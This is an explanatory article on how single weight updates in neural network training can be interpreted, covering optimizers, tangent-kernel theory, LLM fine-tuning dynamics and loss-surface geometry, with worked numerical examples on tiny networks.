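# Interpreting individual weight updates in neural network training

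## What a weight update is and what it means to interpret one

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program runs it on some examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that should make them less wrong. It then repeats this step with other examples. A weight update is the change to all of the weights in one step. Large models go through many updates. The training run in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covered 45 trillion tokens (the fragments into which such systems cut text and images) in batches of 100.6 million, or about 447,000 updates.

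Interpreting a weight update means explaining, in terms a person can follow, what the update does, what it carries over from the data, or what it contributes to the finished network. Most work on understanding neural networks starts from the finished weights instead. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that researchers have widely studied the opacity of a network's predictions but have studied the opacity of its learning far less. Learning is opaque even though anyone who runs the training can print every weight before and after every step, because we lack an explanation of what those numbers mean. Some argue that a single update has no intelligible explanation at all.

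### One step on a network with two weights

The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs on some examples lie from the right ones. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, at the current weights: each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one weight went up slightly while the others stayed put. Moving all the weights against the gradient is the locally steepest way down. The learning rate sets how far to go, and the update rule of gradient descent is

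new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

A network with two weights, a and b, is enough to see the rule at work. It multiplies its input by a and the result by b, so for an input of 1 the output is ab. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, analyses gradient descent on losses of this form and describes the set-up as a "two layer, single neuron linear model"; *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) treats longer chains of the same kind. If the right output is 1, a natural loss is

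L = ½(ab − 1)².

The slope with respect to a is (ab − 1)b, and with respect to b it is (ab − 1)a. If a and b both start at 0.7, the output is 0.49, the error is −0.51, the loss is 0.1301, and both slopes are −0.51 × 0.7 = −0.357. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight goes up by 0.0357, to 0.7357. This raises the output to 0.5413 and lowers the loss to 0.1052.

The slope for a depends on b. If the step had started at a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, a would have moved by only 0.0093 and b by 0.0651, even though a and the target were the same as before. Stein and Raidl treat this as feedback, because each weight's step depends on a gradient evaluated at all the current weights, and that step then changes the gradient for the next one. The size of one weight's movement therefore can't be interpreted on its own.

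Slopes also change during the step. Starting from a = b = 0.7, multiplying each slope by the distance its weight moved predicts a fall in loss of 0.0255, but the actual fall is 0.0248. Most of the difference comes from curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction at a point. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, limits how long a step can be before it overshoots. The sharpness is 0.51 at this starting point.

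### From one example to a mini-batch

Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), because processing the whole training set at every step would take too much computation. At each step, SGD draws a mini-batch, a comparatively small and usually random set of training examples, and averages their gradients. The gradient from a single example is called its per-example gradient.

Suppose the two-weight network, again at a = b = 0.7, trains on a mini-batch of two examples, both with input 1, one with target 1 and the other with target 0.2. For each weight, the slope is −0.357 on the first example and +0.203 on the second. The average slope is −0.077, so both weights rise by 0.0077. The loss on the first example falls from 0.1301 to 0.1246, and the loss on the second rises from 0.0421 to 0.0453, so the average loss falls even though one prediction gets worse. Similarly, an update that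 lowers the loss on the batch can raise it on the rest of the training set.

In a commercial model, each update averages over so many tokens that any one document is likely to account for very little of it. A 1,000-token document makes up about one part in 100,000 of a batch in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Its influence on the update can be larger or smaller than that, since examples with larger gradients count for more in the average.

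### Why the applied update differs from the batch's gradient

In the rule above, the update is the batch's gradient times a constant, but almost no large training run uses that rule unchanged. The optimizer, the program that turns gradients into updates, also mixes in earlier gradients, rescales the result and adds a term that does not come from the loss.

With momentum, the optimizer follows a running average of gradients instead of the current gradient alone, and the weight of each past gradient is multiplied by a factor β at every step. *Why Momentum Really Works* gives the popular picture of a heavy ball rolling downhill, whose inertia smooths out small bumps. A common setting is β = 0.9, the value in the example that PyTorch, a widely used software library, gives for its SGD optimizer. The current gradient then has a coefficient of 0.1 in the average, the one before it 0.09, and the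 one before that 0.081. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, calculate that about half of the total weight lies on the latest six gradients. The weighted mean age of the gradients is nine steps, a lag that Zhou, Liu and Lan (2019), in *Introducing LCA*, describe as a delay in the information that drives learning.

Some software adds the current gradient in full to 0.9 times the old total. Each gradient's share of the step stays the same, but steps in a steady direction grow to ten times the length, as *Momentum*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, derives from the factor 1/(1 − β). In the two-weight network, the first step from a = b = 0.7 is 0.0357, as before. The second is 0.0659, and nearly half of that, 0.0321, comes from the first gradient. After a few dozen steps, the current batch's share falls to about a tenth if the gradients are of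 similar size. When successive gradients point in different directions, momentum can push a weight in a direction that raises the loss on the current batch.

How far back gradients carry useful information is unsettled. Pagliardini and colleagues added a second, much slower average with β = 0.9999, which puts half its weight on roughly the last 6,930 gradients. A 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained this way on 101 billion tokens performed about as well as one trained with a standard optimizer on 197 billion. An update from such an optimizer can hardly be attributed to any particular batch.

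Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, also rescales every weight's step separately. It keeps one running average of the gradient, m, and another of the squared gradient, v, corrects both for having started at zero, and moves each weight by

learning rate × m / √v

Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times the ratio of m to the square root of v, against the sign of m. Here m and v are running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient, corrected for starting at zero, and a tiny constant in the denominator avoids division by zero. Multiplying all the gradients by 100 leaves the ratio the same, so the learning rate approximately bounds the step whatever the size of the slopes. On the first step, the ratio is plus or minus 1 for every weight with a nonzero slope. From a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, plain gradient descent moves b seven times as far as a,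 while Adam moves both by 0.001 at its default learning rate, so the two updates differ in direction as well as length. With the default decay factor of 0.999, v averages over about a thousand steps, so the size of a weight's current step depends on gradients from long before the current batch.

Weight decay, the term in the update that does not come from the loss, shrinks each weight slightly towards zero at every step. Programmers used to implement it by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that Adam rescales this penalty's gradient along with the rest, so weights with large typical gradients shrink less than the others. The paper's variant, AdamW, instead shrinks every weight directly and at the same rate. In the notation of *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), which follows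 PyTorch's version, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηζ at each step, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the decay coefficient, so even a weight whose gradient has always been zero moves.

Weight decay has a small effect at each step, but the effect compounds over training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives a learning rate of 0.00026 for most of training and a decay coefficient of 0.1. If the two are multiplied, as in PyTorch, each step shrinks every weight, and every earlier update's contribution to it, by 0.0026 per cent. At that rate, decay alone would halve an update's direct contribution in about 27,000 steps. If an early update still affects the finished model, that is mostly because later updates built on it.

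In recent practice, the update differs even more from the gradient. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on an earlier model from the same company, describes using the Muon optimizer for most parameters and AdamW for a few parts, such as the embeddings, the weights that turn tokens into vectors. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, gives Muon's full name as "MomentUm Orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz". Muon takes the momentum for a whole matrix of weights and evens it out, so that directions in which the gradients were weak get about as large a step as those in which they were strong. The *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* recipe then fixes the typical size of the entries in each update matrix at 0.18 before applying the learning rate. During the main phase of training, a typical weight in those matrices therefore moves by about 0.00005 per step, regardless of how surprising the batch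 was.

Many recipes also clip the gradient, scaling all of it down whenever its length exceeds a limit. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) used a limit of 1.0 for its language models. Learning-rate schedules also scale updates, but gradually over the run. DeepSeek's learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak by the end, so late updates are smaller than early ones for reasons unrelated to the data.

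### Effect, content and role

"What does this update mean?" can ask for at least three things, and the two-weight network gives a different answer to each.

The effect of an update is the change it makes to the network's predictions. The first step from a = b = 0.7 raises the output for input 1 from 0.49 to 0.5413. Any claim about an effect must specify the examples it applies to. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, measure learning by the loss on the whole training set, although each update is computed from a batch.

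The content of an update is the information it encodes about the data. Someone who knows the weights, the learning rate and the size of that first step can work backwards to the target. Dividing 0.0357 by 0.1 × 0.7 gives an error of 0.51, and adding the output of 0.49 gives the target, exactly 1. The same calculation on the mini-batch with targets 1 and 0.2 gives their mean, 0.6, which is neither example's target, because averaging loses information about individual examples. Applied to the second momentum step as if it were a plain gradient step, the calculation gives a wrong target of 1.44, because it ignores the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients.

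The role of an update is what it contributes to the finished model, which we find by asking how the model would have turned out without it. In this example, the first step has almost no role, because without it the run is one step behind but still ends at ab = 1. An update can therefore have a clear effect and readable content but make no lasting difference. A tiny update can also make a large difference to the finished model, for instance near a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss still falls in some directions, because it can determine which direction the run takes.

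Questions about role usually need a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, so that the run can be restarted with something changed. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes runs that trained with Muon up to a chosen step, then restarted from that checkpoint with AdamW. AdamW needed a starting value for its average of squared gradients, because the weights alone do not determine the next update. A comparison that restores the weights but not the optimizer's running averages therefore introduces an unintended change.

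Each of these questions also requires choosing a unit, which can be a single weight's change, the change to the whole weight vector, or one example's share of that change. With plain SGD, the shares are exact because the update is an average and each example contributes one term. With Adam, every example in the batch also affects the divisors, so splitting the update requires a convention, such as holding the divisors fixed. Clipping and Muon also make a convention necessary.

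A single weight is the easiest unit to measure and probably the hardest to describe in words. Many networks appear to use distributed representations, which spread each concept over many neurons (the network's basic computing units) and use each neuron for many concepts. In such a network, changing one weight affects many concepts slightly. Circuits are larger and often easier to name. A circuit is a group of weights and neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a word that appeared earlier in the text. Circuits typically take many updates to form, so it is hard to credit any single update with producing one.

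Research methods differ in the question they address and the unit they examine. Loss change allocation, the method of Zhou and colleagues, divides a step's effect on the loss among single weights; in the two-weight example, each weight gets half. Other methods estimate how a step on one example changes the prediction for another, or try to recover words and images from a whole gradient. To find the role of one example, experimenters retrain the model without it and compare the two results. The difference can be zero even when the example's share of its update was large and easy to interpret.

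## Theory of a single step: which predictions it changes

An update computed from one example also changes the network's predictions for other examples, because all predictions depend on the same weights. For a short enough step, calculus gives the size and direction of each change.

### The first-order formula

A network with a single output f(x) takes one step of plain gradient descent on an example x, with learning rate η and loss L on that example. The loss depends on the weights only through the output, so by the chain rule its gradient is L′ × ∇f(x), where L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output and ∇f(x) lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight. The step therefore changes the weights by −η × L′ × ∇f(x).

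To find the effect on another example x′, multiply each weight's movement by the slope of f(x′) with respect to that weight, and add up the products. This is a first-order approximation, since it treats f(x′) as a straight line over the step. The result is

Δf(x′) ≈ −η × L′ × K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x).

Researchers call K the tangent kernel. K is positive when the weight changes that raise the output on x also raise the output on x′, and negative when they lower the output on x′. It is zero when the two outputs depend on different weights, or when the products for different weights cancel. For a mini-batch, the change in f(x′) is approximately the average of the changes each example would produce on its own.

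Adding a second input to the earlier two-weight network gives a simple example of the formula. The network now computes b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) and starts at a₁ = 0.7, a₂ = 0.1 and b = 0.7. It takes one training step on the input (1, 0) with target 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Before the step, the output on (1, 0) is 0.49 and L′ is −0.51, so the formula predicts that the output on any other input will change by 0.051 times that input's tangent kernel with (1, 0).

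| Input | Tangent kernel with (1, 0) | Predicted change in output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training example | 0.980 | 0.0500 | 0.0513 |
| (0.9, 0.2), a similar input | 0.896 | 0.0457 | 0.0468 |
| (0, 1), a dissimilar input | 0.070 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |

The output for (0, 1) rises slightly even though that input has nothing in common with the training example, because both inputs pass through b. Similarity here depends on the network's current weights as well as the inputs. If a₂ were −0.1, the same step would lower the output for (0, 1).

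Applying the same reasoning to the loss on x′ gives a change of −η times the dot product of the two examples' loss gradients. Methods such as *LESS* (2024) sum this quantity over training to estimate an example's influence.

### When the formula holds

For the input (1, 0), the output is a₁b, so its exact change is bΔa₁ + a₁Δb + Δa₁Δb. The first-order formula drops Δa₁Δb. With a learning rate of 0.1, the dropped term is 0.0013 and the predicted change is 0.0500. Multiplying the learning rate by ten multiplies the predicted change by ten and the dropped term by a hundred. With a learning rate of 2, the formula predicts an output of 1.49 and a fall in loss from 0.13 to 0.12. The actual output is 2.00, and the loss rises to 0.50.

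In larger networks too, the error grows with the square of the step's length, and faster where the output curves sharply along the step. A low learning rate alone does not guarantee accuracy, because a large gradient can still make the step long. Long steps can also make training oscillate.

The tangent kernel also assumes plain gradient descent. For any other optimizer, we can still approximate the change in loss on x′ by the dot product of that loss's gradient with the update, as *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025) does in a study of training data selection. But the update is no longer a multiple of the gradient on x, and this can reverse the sign of the effect. Suppose the loss on x has slopes of 0.5 and 0.1 for two weights, and the loss on x′ has slopes of 0.1 and −0.3. The dot product of these gradients is 0.02, so a plain gradient step on x also lowers the loss on x′. Adam's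 first step lowers both weights by the same amount, which raises the loss on x′.

### Three factors in a language model's update

A language model has one output, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended the first-order formula to this case. After a step on a context x whose correct next token is y, the log-probabilities for another context x′ change by approximately

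Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y).

G is the slope of the loss with respect to each logit. For the usual language-modelling loss, G equals the model's probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, the step pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 0.7 and pushes each other logit down in proportion to its probability. K is again the tangent kernel, now a table with an entry for every pair of logits, and it converts the push on x into changes in the logits for x′. A converts these logit changes into changes in log-probability by subtracting their probability-weighted average from each one, since probabilities must sum to one.

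Ren and Sutherland's proof covers one step of plain gradient descent on one example, with an error that grows with the square of the learning rate. To reason about longer training, they also assume that one example's influences on the others stay fairly stable relative to one another. This is weaker than assuming a constant kernel, which is approximately right for very wide networks with suitable starting weights and tiny learning rates.

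A small image classifier for handwritten digits illustrates the factors. A step on a picture of a 4 raised the predicted probability of "4" for other 4s. It also raised that probability for a similar-looking digit from another class, where "4" was wrong, and barely affected predictions for dissimilar digits. These effects accumulated over training, and the network gave noticeably more probability to "9" on pictures of 4s.

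For language models, they fine-tuned six models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two datasets of questions with a preferred and a rejected response. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the questions. During ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses:

- The preferred responses became steadily more likely.
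- Rephrasings of them became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, although the models never trained on them.
- Random words, and the preferred response with its words shuffled, became less likely throughout.
- Preferred responses to other questions in the training set became more likely, even as answers to the wrong question.

The three factors account for this pattern. Similar responses have a large tangent kernel with the training response, so early steps raise their probability. As the model becomes confident in the training response, G shrinks and this effect weakens, while competition for probability makes the alternatives less likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the last finding in the list explains some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with material from another. Because they recorded averages over 500 questions and 25 updates at a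 time, their curves support the general account but do not test the formula's prediction for any single step.

A response also has many tokens, and a step on it adds up the pushes from every position. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this complication by applying the formula only to the first token of the response.

### The squeezing effect

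Some training methods also make certain responses less likely. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example contains a preferred and a rejected response, and the loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Researchers had already noticed that both responses often become less likely during DPO, and Ren and Sutherland explained which responses become more likely instead.

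Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and a training step pushes the least likely one down with a strength of 1. Its logit falls by 0.99, and the logit of each other token rises by that token's probability. The new probabilities are 0.890, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002. The least likely token lost less than 0.01, but the most likely token gained 0.09, mostly from the two tokens that were not in the training example. Pushing down the most likely token instead gives 0.743, 0.198, 0.047 and 0.011, so the other three all gain.

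Ren and Sutherland call the first outcome the squeezing effect. They proved that a downward push always lowers the probability of the rejected token and raises that of the most likely other token. If all tokens are equally likely before the step, the others share the lost probability equally. If one token dominates, the rest tend to fall with the rejected one, especially when the rejected token was already improbable. The proof is for a softmax classifier with fixed internal features, where the step changes only the output weights.

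The language models behaved as this analysis predicts. During DPO, nearly all the responses that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including preferred ones. Meanwhile, the log-probability of a sequence made from the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the training data). To test a remedy, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when it began. The probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT favoured the modified model over the baseline in 69% of comparisons and Claude 3 did so in 60%, although both had slightly favoured the baseline before DPO.

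This is good evidence that pushing down improbable responses does harm, but weaker evidence about how much of the harm comes from squeezing. Real DPO steps also push the preferred response up. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this can cancel the downward push where the two responses share a context, but they left the interaction to later work. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in models that process images and text to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO automatically weakens the push on pairs that the model separates well, but according to that paper, often not by enough.

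### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and receives a reward for each. A policy-gradient update pushes the probability of a response up or down according to its advantage, a measure of how good its reward was relative to some standard. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, write the gradient as the average of the advantage times the gradient of the response's log-probability. For a single token, the softmax's slopes then give the change in each logit:

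Δzᵢ = η × A × (1[token i was sampled] − pᵢ).

In this formula, A is the advantage, pᵢ is the token's current probability, and the bracketed 1 becomes 0 for tokens the model did not sample. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an advantage of 1, sampling a token with probability 0.25 raises its logit by 0.075 and lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.5 by 0.05. If every token had the same advantage, these changes would average to zero over the model's own samples, so the average update depends only on differences in advantage. The formula is exact when training adjusts the logits directly. In a real network, the tangent kernel distorts the changes and spreads them to other contexts.

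RRV and colleagues used this kind of step to compare confident and undecided models. If the sampled token has probability 1 − ε, one step changes that probability by about ηAε². If the model divides its probability equally among N tokens, the change is about ηA(1/N)(1 − 1/N). For the same reward, the token's probability therefore changes by roughly 0.0001 × ηA in a confident model with ε = 0.01, but by about 0.25 × ηA in a model split evenly between two tokens.

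They also proved that a negative advantage moves most of the lost probability to the other likely tokens. This redistribution causes squeezing, but RRV and colleagues regard it as useful because in their setting the other likely tokens begin alternative ways of solving the problem. Whether it helps depends on which tokens the model already makes likely. A model sampling its own responses rarely produces very improbable tokens, so the severe squeezing in the four-token example should be less common. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, extends the three-factor analysis to GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and derives a per-token score that can identify harmful tokens before the update.

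### What the first step must do

Using the first-order formula requires computing the gradients first. Researchers have fixed the data or the starting weights to prove more specific results about what one step does.

An early paper, *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba et al., 2022), analyses a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights take a single gradient step from random starting values. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target depends on one direction in the input. The step turns the neurons towards a shared direction that correlates with the target's direction. With a small learning rate, the resulting features are better than random ones but no better than the best linear model. With a learning rate that grows as the square root of the number of neurons, they can outperform many methods with fixed features. The proof assumes that the numbers of input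 dimensions, neurons and examples all grow to infinity in proportion.

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) showed that a first step can encode shared meaning that the labels do not contain. Its toy data describe coloured shapes, such as a dark red small circle, and each combination of colour and shape has its own label. The label for "red circle" is therefore as different from the label for "red square" as from the label for "blue star". The model adds up a learned vector for each input token, scales the sum to unit length, and passes it to a fixed classifier that treats all labels symmetrically.

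After one step of gradient descent on the whole training set, the change in the vector for each example is approximately proportional to

W × (I + mBᵀB),

where W is the classifier, I is the identity matrix, m is the number of examples per label, and BᵀB counts the attributes that two labels share. With five examples per label, the vector for a red circle moves towards its own label with a coefficient of 11. The coefficient is 5 for each label that shares its colour or shape and 0 for labels that share neither, before the classifier subtracts the average. The sharing arises because all red examples use some of the same token vectors, so a step on one moves the others too, just as the dissimilar input (0, 1) moved with (1, 0) through b.

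The theorem requires more than one example per label, nearly uniform starting predictions, and starting vectors that have nearly equal lengths and are almost unrelated to their correct labels. Zhao and colleagues proved that if training also reaches the best possible solution, the semantic structure disappears by the end. Their experiments with small transformers showed the same rise and decline. In the colour-and-shape task, semantic structure was clear after 30 updates and had weakened after 10,000. These runs used Adam and repeated the same data many times, whereas language models usually see most of their data once. In this setting, the finished model largely loses the semantic content of an update.

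*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) considers a teacher network and a student network that start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs, with squared error or cross-entropy as its loss. The paper proves that the dot product of the two updates is positive or zero. If it is positive, the student's step also lowers the teacher's loss, even if the inputs have nothing to do with that loss.

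The three-weight network shows why. The teacher takes the step from the table, which raises its output for (0, 1) from 0.07 to 0.07357. The student starts from the same weights and trains for one step on only (0, 1), with 0.07357 as its target. This step raises b by about 0.00004, which raises the student's output for (1, 0) from 0.49 to 0.490025, towards the target of 1 that only the teacher trained on. If the student had started with a₁ = −0.7, the same step would have moved this output from −0.49 to −0.490025, away from 1.

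The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not a minimum size, and the effect in this example is tiny. The theorem also doesn't cover longer training. However, Cloud and colleagues found transfer in fine-tuned language models. They prompted a teacher model to prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, an effect that someone reading only the numbers would have missed. The transfer generally failed when the two models had different starting weights, as the theorem suggests.

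### The output layer limits what an update can do

G describes the change a step would make if it could adjust every logit directly. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, showed that an ordinary language model can't make that change. For each context, the model computes a hidden state of D numbers, which the output layer multiplies by a matrix to produce V logits, one per token. V is usually far larger than D. In one of their models, V was 49,152 and D was 4,096.

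Stack the logits for all contexts into a table. The table is the product of the hidden states H and the output matrix W, so an update changes it by

(H + ΔH)ΔWᵀ + ΔH Wᵀ.

Each of the two terms has rank at most D, so its rows are all combinations of at most D patterns. The whole change therefore has rank at most 2D, or 8,192 in this model. Godey and Artzi proved that, under mild conditions on the data, the ideal change has rank close to V, so no update can match it.

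Godey and Artzi measured how much of the logit gradient passes back through the output layer to the rest of the network, since the rank alone does not show how much the mismatch matters. In five families of language models, the lost part was 95–99% as long as the full gradient. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the surviving part was about 14–31% as long. The output layer's small size explains only part of the loss. A relatively small number of directions carries 50–70% of the gradient's signal, but the trained output layers do not align with them.

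To test the consequences, they trained eight models with the same 4,096-dimensional transformer but different limits on the rank of the output layer. The full-rank model needed only 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after about 11 billion. A lower rank also restricts the predictions a model can express, so they ran a second experiment in which that restriction should not matter. It used an artificial language in which each sequence repeated a single symbol. A hidden state of two numbers would be enough in principle, but a model with 576 did worse as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried. Scarcer data may explain part of the failure, because the total amount of training text stayed the same, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary but only about 300 times in the largest.

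Some of the mismatch is needed for the network to generalize, because an update that matched the ideal change exactly would leave predictions in every context outside the batch unchanged. But the result does make updates harder to interpret. The push on the logits is easy to put into words, such as "make this token more likely and those less likely", but most of it never reaches the weights below the output layer.

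### From one step to a whole run

The rank limit holds for any optimizer and any step length. The other results depend on assumptions of short steps, plain gradient descent, simplified networks or some combination of these. They do not directly cover an update made with AdamW or Muon in a large model. An experiment can agree with their predictions without showing that these assumptions hold.

Using one-step results to explain a long run requires a further assumption about how the tangent kernel changes. In the three-weight network, the single step in the table already raises the kernel between (0, 1) and (1, 0) from 0.070 to 0.074. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found much larger changes in language models, where the influence between some types of token, such as opening and closing brackets, reversed sign during training. A measurement of how training on one example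 affects the prediction on another may therefore be wrong at a later checkpoint.

Some researchers assume a fixed kernel to keep the explanation simple. In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) treat the gradients as fixed at their starting values throughout fine-tuning, and split each into a content direction, tied to a fact, and a surface direction, tied to the wording or medium. In their model, training on the same question as text, speech and an image puts more of the update in the content direction. If the surface directions are perpendicular to one another, equal in length to the content direction, and irrelevant to a paraphrase, the share of the gain that carries over to that paraphrase rises from a half with one version to three quarters with three. In their experiments, the method raised recall on paraphrased questions from 42.3% to 57.5%. This fits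 the theory, but recall measures the finished model's answers, not the direction of any update.

An exact formula for every step would not be enough to determine an update's role in the finished model. Without that update, the later updates would have been different, and a sum of one-step effects along the original run leaves out those differences.

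## Saddle points, local minima and oscillation: how position affects what a step means

Every setting of the weights has a loss, so we can picture the loss as a surface over the space of weights and training as a path down it. The same update rule produces very different steps depending on where the weights are on this surface. In some places, an update barely changes the loss but makes later progress possible. In a steep valley, an update may mostly bounce the weights from one wall to the other.

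### A saddle point in the two-weight network

The two-weight network has the loss ½(ab − 1)² for an input and target of 1. At a = b = 0 both slopes are zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. The origin is a saddle point. A small step from it along a = b makes the output positive and lowers the loss, while a small step along a = −b makes the output negative and raises the loss. The Hessian at the origin has an eigenvalue of −1 along a = b and 1 along a = −b.

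Slopes are small near a saddle, so steps are short. From a = b = 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises each weight by 0.0099 and lowers the loss by 0.0021. A step from a = b = 0.7 with the same learning rate lowers the loss by 0.0248, twelve times as much. However, the early step makes each weight about 10% larger, and the next step adds about 10% to that, so the growth compounds. The run needs 24 steps to get past 0.7. The first 12 lower the loss by 0.077, and the next 12 by 0.297.

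The contribution of the first step depends on when training stops. If training stops after 24 steps, a run without the first step ends with a loss of 0.141 instead of 0.115, a difference more than twelve times the step's immediate effect on the loss. If training continues until the output reaches 1, the difference disappears.

A small update near a saddle can also determine where the run ends. From a = 0.1 and b = −0.1, gradient descent shrinks both weights towards zero and gets stuck at the origin. Adding 0.001 to both weights at the start leads to a minimum where both are positive, and subtracting 0.001 leads to one where both are negative. In this network the two minima give the same function, because the signs cancel. In a larger network, a similarly small change could decide which of several neurons learns to detect a feature.

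### Do poor local minima matter?

A poor local minimum is a point where the loss is well above its best value but no small movement lowers it. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points are a more serious obstacle. A crude calculation shows why the number of weights matters. A point with zero gradient is an ordinary minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If each direction independently had an equal chance of curving up or down, about one in a million zero-gradient points in 20 dimensions would be a minimum.

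Real curvatures do not behave like independent coin tosses, so Dauphin and colleagues relied on statistical physics, random matrix theory and experiments. They argued that high-loss plateaus surround saddle points, slow learning dramatically and give the false impression of a local minimum.

Poor local minima exist, at least in small networks. Suppose the two-weight network passes its first product through a ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a is negative, the output is 0 whatever b is, and small changes to either weight leave the loss at 0.5. Gradient descent can't leave this flat region. A wide network usually has other neurons that can still lower the loss, so one inactive neuron doesn't necessarily stop training.

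Recent theory attributes plateaus in training mainly to saddle points rather than poor local minima. This is a working assumption, not a proof that large networks have no poor minima. A short update can't distinguish between the two, because gradients are small near both.

### Training that moves from saddle to saddle

If all the starting weights are very small, training begins near the saddle at the origin and may pass close to several others. The loss then alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops. According to the summary of earlier work in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), the network appears to become more complex as it moves from one saddle to the next.

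Adding a second pair of weights reproduces this pattern on a small scale. The new pair produces a separate output with a target of 0.25, and all four weights start at 0.1. Near the origin, each step multiplies the first pair by about 1.1 but the second pair by only about 1.025. After 24 steps, the first output has reached 0.52, with a target of 1, while the second is still at about 0.03. The second output also reaches its target, but long after the first.

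*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the timing for networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear function between them. The task splits into independent patterns, called modes, each with a strength σ. The network learns the strongest mode first, and each mode appears at a time proportional to 1/σ. If the modes start at a size of order ρ, training stays near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time of order one. Similarly, starting the two-weight network at 0.01 instead of 0.1 adds about 24 steps of waiting but doesn't change how long the subsequent drop takes.

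During a plateau, the network's predictions barely seem to change, but the updates are multiplying the next mode, which is still too small to see. Measuring only the change in predictions would therefore make these updates appear to do almost nothing.

This account is less certain for practical networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses how deep ReLU networks escape their first saddle, and notes that earlier theory for deep non-linear networks relied on those networks behaving like linear ones. Experimenters have seen several plateaus in deep ReLU networks, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* describes a proof covering all of training as an open problem. The theory also assumes very small starting weights, so a plateau in an ordinary run doesn't prove that the weights are near a saddle.

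### Sharpness and the edge of stability

Later in training, large updates can make little progress because high curvature causes them to overshoot. On a one-dimensional loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step lands on the other side of the minimum, farther away than before.

The two-weight network reaches zero loss anywhere on the curve ab = 1, and the sharpness there is a² + b². The minimum at (1, 1) has a sharpness of 2, so gradient descent is stable there only for learning rates below 1. At (2, 0.5) the sharpness is 4.25 and the limit is 0.47. Both minima give the same outputs, but gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.6 can settle only at the first. The table shows a run with that learning rate starting near the second.

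| Step | a | b | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.89 | 1.68 | 0.228 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 1.59 | 0.87 | 1.38 | 0.073 |
| 7 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.045 |
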